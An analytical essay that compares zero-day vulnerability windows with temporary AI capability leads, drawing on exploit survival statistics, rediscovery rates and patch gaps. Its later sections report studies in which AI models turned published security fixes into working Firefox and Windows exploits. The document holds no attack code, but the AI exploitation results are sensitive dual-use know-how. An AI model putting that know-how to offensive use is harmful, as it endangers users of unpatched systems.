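# Zero-day exploit windows as an analogy for short-lived AI leads

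## What a zero-day window is and why it is compared with an AI lead

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Anyone who knows about the flaw can break into systems whose owners have no fix to install. That advantage lasts until someone else finds the flaw or the maker fixes it, and the holder rarely knows in advance when that will happen.

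A company or country whose AI models are a few months ahead of everyone else's seems to be in a similar position. It can do things its rivals can't until they catch up. States have found, hoarded, used and lost zero-days for years, and enough of this has become public to give some idea of what a short technical advantage is worth. There is much less evidence about AI leads, which is the main reason for looking at zero-days.

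### One flaw from start to finish

An invented example introduces the vocabulary. A company sells Harbour, a program that lets office staff log in to their employer's network from home. In March 2021, one of its programmers writes a routine that copies the user's name into memory with room for 256 characters, but forgets to check that the name fits. A longer name spills over into the neighbouring memory (a "buffer overflow"), and a carefully composed one can make the machine run the sender's commands. Thousands of offices install the new version, and nobody knows about the flaw.

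A *vulnerability* is a bug that lets someone do what the system should prevent. Most software has many bugs, and many of them are no use to an attacker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study of 207 exploits by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code before thorough review.

In June 2022 an analyst at a foreign intelligence agency finds the flaw. Three weeks later the agency has an *exploit*, a working program that sends the overlong name and takes over the machine. That is about the normal time, as the median in Ablon and Bogart's data was 22 days. Harbour's maker still doesn't know about the flaw, so this is a *zero-day*. The name is usually explained as the number of days the maker has known. The agency has no immediate use for the exploit and adds it to its *stockpile*, the set of undisclosed vulnerabilities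 and exploits it keeps for later.

Keeping the flaw secret is risky because offices in the agency's own country run Harbour too. If the agency tells the maker, those offices get a fix and the agency loses its exploit. Much of the argument over such decisions is about *rediscovery*, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. If rivals have probably found it, secrecy mostly leaves one's own side exposed, but if they probably haven't, disclosure gives up a useful exploit for little protection. The agency could also use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, included this possibility in a list of considerations for such cases that he published in 2014 and that Ablon and Bogart reprint.

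In March 2023 the agency uses the exploit against a foreign ministry and a telephone company. The exploit only gets the agency in, so the agency also installs an *implant*, a second program that maintains the access and does the spying, in this case by copying mail. Ten months later, in January 2024, a technician at the ministry notices a login server sending data abroad at night, finds the break-in, traces it to the flaw and tells Harbour's maker. In February the maker publishes a *patch*, a corrected version of the code, and urges every customer to install it.

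From that day the flaw is an *n-day*, meaning that it is public and a fix is available, but it is still present on every machine whose owner has not updated. Criminals who had never heard of Harbour can now compare the old code with the new and write exploits. The ministry installs the patch within hours. The telephone company installs it within a week but doesn't search for implants, so the agency goes on reading the company's mail until April 2025. A regional hospital installs the patch in November 2024, after criminals have already broken in. The last vulnerable copy sits on a forgotten machine in a warehouse until someone unplugs it in February 2026.

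### Three periods inside one window

The *exploit window* is the time during which a vulnerability can be used against a given target, from its discovery until that target has the fix. The same flaw can therefore have windows of different lengths for different targets. Harbour's lasts 20 months for the ministry, 29 for the hospital and 44 for the warehouse. The window also contains three periods that start and stop for different reasons.

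| Period | Starts when | Ends when | Length in the Harbour example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays secret | the agency finds it | someone else finds it | 19 months |
| An attack goes unnoticed | the agency breaks in | the victim finds the intruder | 10 months (ministry), 25 months (telephone company) |
| A target stays unpatched (the *patch gap*) | the maker publishes the fix | the owner installs it | hours (ministry), 9 months (hospital), 2 years (warehouse) |

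The telephone company is an awkward case because the attack continued for more than a year after the exploit window closed in February 2024. A patch fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove attackers who have already used it to get in.

Estimates of how long zero-days last can differ widely because they start from different events. Ablon and Bogart give an average of 6.9 years from a flaw's private discovery to its public disclosure. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) give an average of 312 days from the first sign of an attack to disclosure. They searched records of files on 11 million computers with Symantec security software for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited were publicly known.

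Their notation gives each date its own symbol. A programmer introduces the flaw at time *t*<sub>v</sub>; attackers first exploit it at *t*<sub>e</sub>; the maker discovers it at *t*<sub>d</sub>; the public learns of it at *t*<sub>0</sub>; the patch appears at *t*<sub>p</sub>; and the last machine gets the patch at *t*<sub>a</sub>. An attack counts as a zero-day attack if exploitation came before disclosure (*t*<sub>0</sub> > *t*<sub>e</sub>), and its length is *t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*<sub>e</sub>. The notation has no symbol for the day the attacker *found* the flaw. In the Harbour example that was June 2022, and the discovery left no trace on anyone else's computer. An outside observer can measure only from first use, nine months later, and so will understate how long the agency had its advantage.

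Definitions of "zero-day" differ. Google's threat analysts count a vulnerability only if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch existed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 of these for 2025. Ablon and Bogart's definition for RAND requires only that no patch be public. While the Harbour exploit was in the stockpile, it was a zero-day by RAND's definition but not by Google's. Tallies like Google's measure detected use, so they are a poor guide to what states hold in reserve.

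The idea of a window goes back at least to the security writer Bruce Schneier (2000), who coined "window of exposure" for the time between a flaw's appearance and the *installation* of its patch. He divided it into five phases: nobody has found the flaw; a few people know of it; someone announces it; someone publishes a tool that automates the attack; the maker issues a patch and owners gradually install it. Schneier plotted the risk to users over time, which depends on how many people can exploit the flaw, and wanted defenders to shrink the area under the curve.

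Schneier drew the curve from the defenders' side, but the agency, as the first holder, is best off in the second phase, when almost no one else has the exploit. The risk to everyone else climbs steeply in the third and fourth phases, once others have it too. So the worst time for the world at large may come after the agency has lost its advantage.

A window can also close without anyone noticing the flaw. Harbour's maker might have rewritten the login routine in 2022 to make it faster and unknowingly removed the flaw from new versions. Ablon and Bogart counted 21 exploits of this kind among their 207. These still worked against older versions of the product but not the current one.

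### What an AI lead has in common with this

A *capability lead* is the time between one developer's or country's AI models reaching a level of capability and a rival's models reaching it. If an American model first manages some task in January and a Chinese one first manages it in August, the American lead is seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap between the two countries has also averaged seven months since 2023. Politicians also measure the lead in months. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead in June 2026 at six to nine months.

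Leads shrink through *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first holder to others. This can happen through independent work, imitation, theft or open release, where a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download and run. Falling costs make diffusion easier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models the effects of developers learning to get the same performance from less computing power. Under the "access effect", a given capability gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The biggest investor has it first, then a smaller competitor, and eventually an individual. Under the "performance effect", everyone's existing budget buys a better model. By the time the individual gets the original capability, the big investor has moved on to something stronger, so the individual has reached the leader's earlier level but has not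 caught up.

An AI lead is usually less secret than a zero-day, since companies sell access to their models and advertise what the models can do. But *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how laboratories keep their strongest systems in-house, sometimes for months. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal-level skill at competition mathematics that it did not plan to release until much later. A rival or government may therefore not know how large the lead is.

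In both a zero-day window and an AI lead, one party can briefly do something that others can neither prevent nor match. A patch prevents an exploit from working on any target that has installed it, no matter who holds the exploit. Rediscovery only lets a second party match the first, whose copy of the exploit still works. A rival laboratory catching up is also matching. The AI counterpart of a patch would be something done on the receiving end, such as software makers repairing the flaws that a new model can find, before anyone uses them in an attack.

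Few writers draw this comparison explicitly, so anyone making it has to combine two literatures. The computer security literature has data on zero-day lifetimes, rediscovery rates and the histories of particular operations. The AI strategy literature consists mostly of argument and modelling about whether an early lead lasts. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) describes two opposing views. In one, rivals invest and imitate, so leads erode, and the only real uncertainty is how fast. In the other, a leader's better technology brings wider use, which brings more data and money, and the gap grows until the follower can't close it. Sytsma's model of two competing economies produces both outcomes, depending on how strong those feedbacks are.

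Anyone who compares an AI lead with a zero-day has already taken a side in that disagreement, because the comparison assumes that the lead will end. If AI leads compound instead, the zero-day record is not a useful guide to them.

### The claim that gives the question its stakes

Even if a rival catches up after about seven months and has everything the leader had, those months are still a reason to worry, because the leader might do something during them that the rival can't undo.

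In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) put a version of this to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. The testimony drew on a paper that Jim Mitre had written a month earlier with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. The first problem Mitre listed was that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike" that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".

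Mitre says only that this might happen, and the example covers retaliation by cyberstrike, not disarming a nuclear power. But the same testimony also says that adopting a technology well has tended to matter more than having it first.

Still, the belief can have effects even if the weapon never exists. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Mitre also warned that rivals' beliefs about such an advantage could matter as much as the technology itself.

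Put in the language of exploits, the wonder weapon is a claim about a window. The attacker would need working exploits for most of the systems that the enemy would use to hit back. All of them would have to stay secret until the strike, and go on working for as long as the strike took. And the damage would have to last, since an enemy that restores its systems in a week can retaliate in a week. No state is known to have done anything on this scale. States have done smaller things that needed some of the same ingredients, though, and four questions make those cases comparable with one another and with an AI lead:

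1. *How long was the window?* This means saying which period is in question, since a flaw can stay secret for years while the attack that uses it lasts an afternoon.
2. *What did the holder do in it?* The intelligence agency in the Harbour example left its exploit on the shelf for eight months and then spied on two targets. It could have spied on two hundred, or wiped their disks.
3. *What remained afterwards?* A *lasting gain* is a benefit that the holder keeps once the advantage that produced it has ended. The ministry's mail is one, because the ministry can't un-leak it. The implant at the telephone company was another, until April 2025.
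4. *What did the closing cost the holder?* The agency lost its exploit, along with any other operation that depended on it. The ministry's investigators got a look at its methods. And any office in its own country that was slow to patch now had criminals to deal with, using a flaw that the agency could have reported in June 2022.

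## How long a vulnerability stays secret

In the Harbour example, the agency's flaw stayed secret for 19 months. It is hard to know whether that is typical, because people who hold zero-days don't publish lists of them. Ablon and Bogart obtained such a list from a private group that finds flaws and sells exploits. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated its collection as a stand-in for a state's stockpile.

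### RAND's 207 exploits

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and notes, covering 2002 to 2016. They recorded up to three dates for each exploit. Its "birth" was the day a researcher found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, its "maturity" was the day the exploit worked reliably, and its "death" was the day an outsider made the flaw public. The analysts each spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and blogs for the death date.

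By March 2016, outsiders had published 75 of the flaws. BUSBY had published another 8 itself, sometimes because it expected someone else to find them soon. Of the rest, 66 were still secret and worked against current products, and 13 were in products that their makers had stopped updating, so they would never be patched. Programmers had unknowingly removed 21 by rewriting code, and the analysts couldn't determine the status of the last 24.

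The time from birth to maturity varied widely around the median of 22 days. BUSBY finished almost a third of its exploits within a week, but one took 955 days. These figures exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which Ablon and Bogart's interviewees said usually takes longer than exploiting it.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, which makes it harder to estimate how long they stayed secret on average. Suppose an agency holds five flaws. Outsiders publish one after a year and another after three years. The other three are still secret, one after two years and two after five. The two published flaws stayed secret for two years on average, but that estimate is too low for the whole group, because the other three have already averaged four years and their final lifetimes are unknown.

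The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research. At each death, it takes the fraction of flaws still under observation that survived, and it multiplies those fractions together. One of five flaws dies at one year, so 4/5 survive. At two years the recently found flaw drops out of the count, because nobody knows what will happen to it after that. One of the remaining three flaws dies at three years, so the estimated chance of lasting more than three years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 percent.

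Ablon and Bogart estimated survival times for the 127 exploits that had a known birth date and were either alive or published by an outsider. A quarter were dead within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years, and a quarter were still alive after 9.53 years. The survival curve stopped well short of zero, so they couldn't read an average life from it. They extended it with an exponential curve, which assumes that a flaw's yearly risk of discovery doesn't change with age. This gave a mean life of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

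An exponential curve with a mean of 6.9 years predicts that a quarter of exploits die within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three-quarters within 9.6. The curve matches the data well except at the start, where a quarter of BUSBY's exploits died within 1.51 years. That is a loss of about 17 percent a year, against 13.5 percent for the curve. The 6.9-year mean therefore understates the risk for someone who needs an exploit for only a few months.

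BUSBY also could not have predicted which exploits would last. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, types of exploit, operating systems, and open and closed source code, and found no statistically significant difference in lifespan. The sample was small, so they may have missed real differences. The one suggestive exception is a group of nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, seven of which died at an average age of 521 days.

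The bought exploits had no birth dates, so they are not among the 127. The sample is selective in other ways too. BUSBY withheld about 20 to 30 exploits, most of them recent, because of current operations. It also chose to work on flaws that customers would want, which may be harder or easier to find than others. And the survival calculation leaves out flaws that programmers removed by accident. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that code changes end the use of more exploits than rediscovery does, although BUSBY's own records list 21 exploits lost to code changes and 75 lost to publication. Whichever is more common, a code change can stop an exploit from working against up-to-date targets while its flaw is still secret, so 6.9 years overestimates an exploit's useful life.

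### Why the yearly rate looks too low

Apart from the 6.9 years, the study's most quoted figure is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. The two figures seem inconsistent. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk is constant, 13.5 percent should expire each year, which is more than twice as many.

This is partly because Ablon and Bogart calculated the yearly rate from a larger stock, which included exploits of uncertain status and those that programmers had removed by accident. These raised the total but were not counted as having become public. New exploits probably lower the rate too, since one that BUSBY found in November had only a few weeks to become public that year.

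The 5.7 percent (more precisely, 5.76) is also a median. Ablon and Bogart calculated the percentage for each year and took the middle value, so a few years with very high percentages hardly affect it. The standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median. With 90-day periods, the median was 0.87 percent, which would compound to only 3.4 percent a year. With 30-day periods, it was zero, because outsiders published none of the vulnerabilities in most months. Over all 14 years, outsiders published about 40 percent of them.

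The average yearly risk of an outsider publishing an exploit in BUSBY's collection was probably between 5.7 and 13.5 percent. The higher figure has its own upward bias, because it leaves out the uncertain and rewritten exploits, and with them many years in which no outsider had published those exploits.

### A stock of ten flaws

Suppose the agency in the Harbour example has ten secret flaws, each with a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery in the coming year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that it loses none of them is 0.943 multiplied by itself ten times:

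0.943<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.56

A holder of ten secret flaws has a 56 percent chance of keeping all ten secret for a year, and on average will lose about half a flaw. At a loss rate of 13.5 percent a year, the chance of keeping all ten falls to 23 percent.

Large operations are much less likely to keep all their flaws secret. At the lower rate, the chance of keeping a hundred flaws secret for a year is about 0.3 percent. A state preparing the kind of "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described would have to expect to lose some flaws while it waited, so it would need to hold spares or strike very soon.

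It is optimistic to assume that flaws are lost independently. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code, and one compared it to children's football, where everybody runs after the ball. In the extreme case, all ten flaws are in the same routine and are lost together, so each year the agency has a 94.3 percent chance of losing nothing and a 5.7 percent chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same as before, but an operation that could have survived losing one flaw can't survive losing all ten. Ablon and Bogart suggest that a few backups for each product may be enough, given how long flaws last, but that works only if the backups are far enough apart in the code.

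### Why other studies give different answers

Bilge and Dumitras' average of 312 days is about an eighth of RAND's 6.9 years. Part of the gap arises because they measured only from the first trace of an attack. They also counted only flaws that attackers used and that later became public. This excluded flaws that were still secret when the study ended, a problem the survival method is designed to correct. Using an exploit also gives victims a chance to notice it. None of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use had exposed one of their flaws, but sellers seldom learn what customers do with an exploit.

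The other disagreement is about rediscovery. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records of reported flaws, which show when two people have reported the same one. Across more than 2,600 flaws, it found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system. The paper's best-known example is Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. It went unnoticed for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

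The first version of the paper, from July 2017, put rediscovery within a year higher, at 15 to 20 percent, compared with RAND's 6 percent, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the apparent duplicates for Chrome had come from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The October revision, which has the figures above, removed them. In that revision, Herr and colleagues also dropped a section on flaws held by intelligence agencies and withdrew the original abstract's suggestion that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

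| Measured by | Flaws counted | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart (survival) | 127 exploits from one seller | the seller finds the flaw | an outsider publishes it | mean of 6.9 years |
| Ablon and Bogart (yearly rate) | most of the same seller's stock | start of each year | end of each year | median of 5.76% published |
| Bilge and Dumitras | flaws that attackers used before disclosure | first trace of an attack | public disclosure | mean of 312 days |
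| Herr and colleagues | over 2,600 flaws reported to makers | first report | a second person's report | 12.7% reported more than once |

Even after the corrections, Herr and colleagues' 12.7 percent is more than double RAND's 5.76 percent, but only RAND's figure is a rate per year. The 12.7 percent is the share of flaws that were ever reported a second time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the repeat reports came within a month of the first. Makers fix the flaws reported to them, and after that there is little left to rediscover. A stockpiled flaw stays unfixed, so if the same bug hunters were looking for it, the chance that one of them would find it within a year could well be higher than 12.7 percent.

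Bug hunters who work for rewards concentrate on famous products, often with similar tools, while BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that would still be secret when a customer wanted them. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the two groups use different methods and so find different flaws. They think the low overlap means either that software contains so many flaws that two searchers seldom pick the same one, or that the flaws are very hard to find. Either explanation can support keeping a flaw secret. If flaws are plentiful, reporting one to the maker protects hardly anybody, because an attacker can use another. If they are very hard to find, an attacker is unlikely to have the same one. Ablon and Bogart add that someone who considers even a small chance of rediscovery too dangerous would still want to disclose the flaw.

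Neither study measures how likely a rival intelligence service is to have the same flaw, which is what a government most needs to know. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) points out that RAND counted flaws that became public, while a rival service would keep its discovery secret. The real overlap could be smaller than RAND's figure if the two services want access to different systems, or larger if they search for flaws in similar ways. Clary adds that the data do not cover theft, which ends a secret without anyone rediscovering the flaw.

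The one small piece of direct evidence comes from 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Herr and colleagues note that others had already found and patched one of five serious flaws in the leak. That is 20 percent, but nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock the five represent, and the researchers advise scepticism.

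### When AI does the searching

All these numbers come from a time when people did most of the searching, with some help from automatic testing tools. Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, argues in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that they no longer describe the market. Her "half-day" is a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, in a product that the leading AI models search heavily. It is still technically a zero-day and works as well as any other, but whoever holds it has to assume that competitors, adversaries and the maker's security team will find it soon.

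She reasons that Anthropic and OpenAI have hired many of the best offensive researchers, whose expertise goes into training models, and that the most popular software is the natural material to train on. Knowledge that was once divided among a few people then becomes available to anyone who can use the model. A buyer might pay for an exploit and find that it already has the same one, or that a rival does. Finding a flaw with an adversary's tool can also spoil the exploit. She concludes that exploit sellers must work much faster, and that the trade in carefully handmade exploits is over or nearly over.

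The most reassuring explanation of RAND's low overlap is that different groups find different flaws because they search differently. That explanation fits badly with two agencies running the same model on the same code, since they are likely to find many of the same flaws. Losses would also come in bunches, because a stronger model could expose a large part of a stockpile in the weeks after its release, including flaws that had survived ten years of human searching. If the yearly rate of rediscovery rose to 30 percent (a made-up figure, for illustration), a stockpile of ten flaws would have a 3 percent chance of surviving the year intact.

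d'Antoine's essay is an informed participant's opinion, though, and it contains no measured lifetimes. Her main statistic is a steep rise in the number of publicly reported flaws, and she concedes that this doesn't translate directly into useful exploits. The argument also applies only to products that the models search heavily. An old industrial controller that few people have a copy of may keep its secrets much longer.

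If a model can find a new flaw in an afternoon, losing an old one matters less to its holder, and an agency can maintain its access to a target without keeping many flaws in reserve. That access would then depend on having a model that finds flaws the software maker's model has missed.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies had already told the US government. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not have the same weaknesses.

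They did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had released the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which gave just as little detail and mentions only discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use".

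Nobody has established that the two companies found the same weaknesses, so this apparent rediscovery may not be one. If they did, two groups found within months of each other something that academic cryptographers had missed, and an AI company that keeps such a discovery secret should expect someone else to make it soon. If they found different weaknesses, the case looks more like BUSBY's, with two skilled searchers and little overlap. Either way, the first company was the only one able to make such discoveries for no more than a few months. The two wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

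They may also both have been late. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If the NSA did, the secret lasted much longer than a few months.

The announcements may shorten the remaining secrecy. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that experienced people can find a flaw from just a hint that it exists in a particular piece of code. Outsiders began looking for hints at once. Soghoian reports that the cryptographic programmer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the NSA wanted operators to abandon, and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods that protects much web traffic. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word more loosely than other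 people. Nobody with official knowledge has confirmed either account.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at risk.

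The December weaknesses had a public fix before anyone announced them, which is strange for a zero-day. The fix is the existing post-quantum standards, which organisations were already moving to because of the threat from quantum computers. Installing them takes far longer than installing a patch. Harbour's maker could repair its flaw by changing one program, but an encryption method is part of thousands of products from different makers, and both ends of a connection have to support its replacement. A bank can't switch off the old method on its servers while its customers' phones still depend on it. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city electrical grids. Some of that equipment will need new hardware.

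Many organisations don't know everywhere they use the old encryption methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's guidance therefore tells operators of sensitive systems to find several of these methods as well as remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI understand the danger and have plenty of engineers, but they still expect their own switch to take until the first half of 2027, although critical systems will be ready earlier. They had originally planned to take several years. Soghoian worries that less capable organisations will now rush, at great expense, and knock important systems offline.

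Finishing the switch won't protect messages that were already recorded, either. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. A software patch can't undo an earlier break-in, but the attacker had to know of the flaw and use it before the patch. An agency can record encrypted traffic without knowing of any weakness. If it recorded a foreign ministry's traffic in 2020 and learned in 2027 of a weakness that let it recover the old keys, it could read the 2020 messages even if the ministry had long since replaced its encryption.

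## What happens after a fix is published

Once Harbour's patch was out, criminals could compare the old code with the new, which security researchers call *patch diffing*. They would see that the login routine now checked the length of the user's name, a strong hint about the flaw in the old version.

Exploiting a flaw after its fix was published used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used.

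Many owners need longer than that. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that owners took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting and 107 days to patch the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so owners may have become faster since.

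With open-source software, the patch gap begins before users can install the fix. Mozilla puts a security fix into Firefox's public source code first and ships the version that contains it later. The median wait was 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, and even someone who installs every update immediately is vulnerable during that wait.

### Why the average attack comes before the fix

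*Time-to-exploit* is the time between the publication of a flaw or its fix and the first known attack that uses the flaw. Google's threat analysts measure it from the patch, so a negative number means the attack came first. Their average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For Harbour it is about −330 days, because the agency used its exploit 11 months before the patch.

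The average of −7 days can't by itself establish that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, which is how Google's *M-Trends 2026* interprets it. One very early exploit can make the average negative. If attackers first exploited nine other flaws exactly 30 days after their patches, the average for those nine and Harbour would be −6 days, even though owners had a month to update in nine of the ten cases.

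Google's counts support the claim, though. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts saw attackers exploit 127 flaws in 2025. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for that year, about seven in ten of those flaws.

The mix of zero-days and n-days has changed since then. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, and about half of that rise came from a jump to 22 in August. The rest, the n-days, rose from roughly 2.5 a month to 7. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI tools to turn patches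 and announcements into exploits than to look for new flaws.

Attacks that begin soon after a patch could push the average time-to-exploit back up. A flaw that attackers first exploit two days after the patch counts as +2, which raises an average of −7, but anyone who takes 87 days to update is exposed to attack for 85 of them.

Google saw attackers exploit 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since some attacks go undetected. The total covers only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those months, according to the news report *Google* (Greig, 2026). It leaves out attacks on older flaws, and attackers had little time to exploit flaws disclosed in August.

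Other trackers get very different results. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, with 71 percent of exploitation starting in the first week. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws, all of high or critical severity. Heaton used 1,656 flaws from a US government catalogue and measured the time until the government confirmed exploitation, which can be long after the first attack. Almost half of those flaws took more than a year, probably partly because confirmation was slow and partly because attackers went back to old flaws on machines that nobody had updated.

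Even for a single flaw, records of the first exploit attempt can differ. The first reports of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw disclosed in October 2026, came 19 minutes after the disclosure. But Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* that Amazon had detected an attempt four days before the disclosure.

### Two experiments with published fixes

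Xiao and colleagues tested how much of an attacker's work a language model can do by itself. They took 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. For each fix, they gave the models the changed lines of code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no access to the internet or to Mozilla's confidential bug reports.

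The first task was to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which proved that the model had found the right flaw. The second was to turn the crash into a working exploit. The researchers checked the exploit by putting a random secret in a file the engine should not be able to reach.

They then ran a similar test on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. An exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

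| Task | Flaws tested | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the old Firefox engine | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Exploit the old Firefox engine | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Crash the old Windows | 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of the old Windows | 21 | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Opus 4.8, a public model that the researchers ran with its safeguards turned off, was not far behind at causing crashes but much worse at turning them into exploits. An earlier public model, Opus 4.5, had caused only 2 of the 18 Firefox crashes.

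Mythos Preview had its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. A real attacker who had the first one that quickly would have had 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired version. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft update service that is probably faster than most, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

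Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview used 13 of those to cause crashes and one of the "unlikely" ones to take full control. The ratings are based on the assumption that attackers are human, so an organisation that uses them to decide what to patch first may now be delaying the wrong patches.

The times in the study are the best of three attempts at each flaw, and they leave out the rest of an attack, such as choosing targets and avoiding detection. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The Firefox test was also easier than a real attack because it used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences, and the researchers told the models which code change was the security fix.

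In October 2026, Epoch AI ran an experiment without those two simplifications. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe testing GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in August and that anyone can download, on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), researchers gave the model a few simple tools and everything public up to each version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and gave it no more help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones mattered for security. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without any clicks from the visitor.

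GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and the construction of a realistic offline test environment. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of one more exploit after this setup is done, and a newcomer would pay more for the first.

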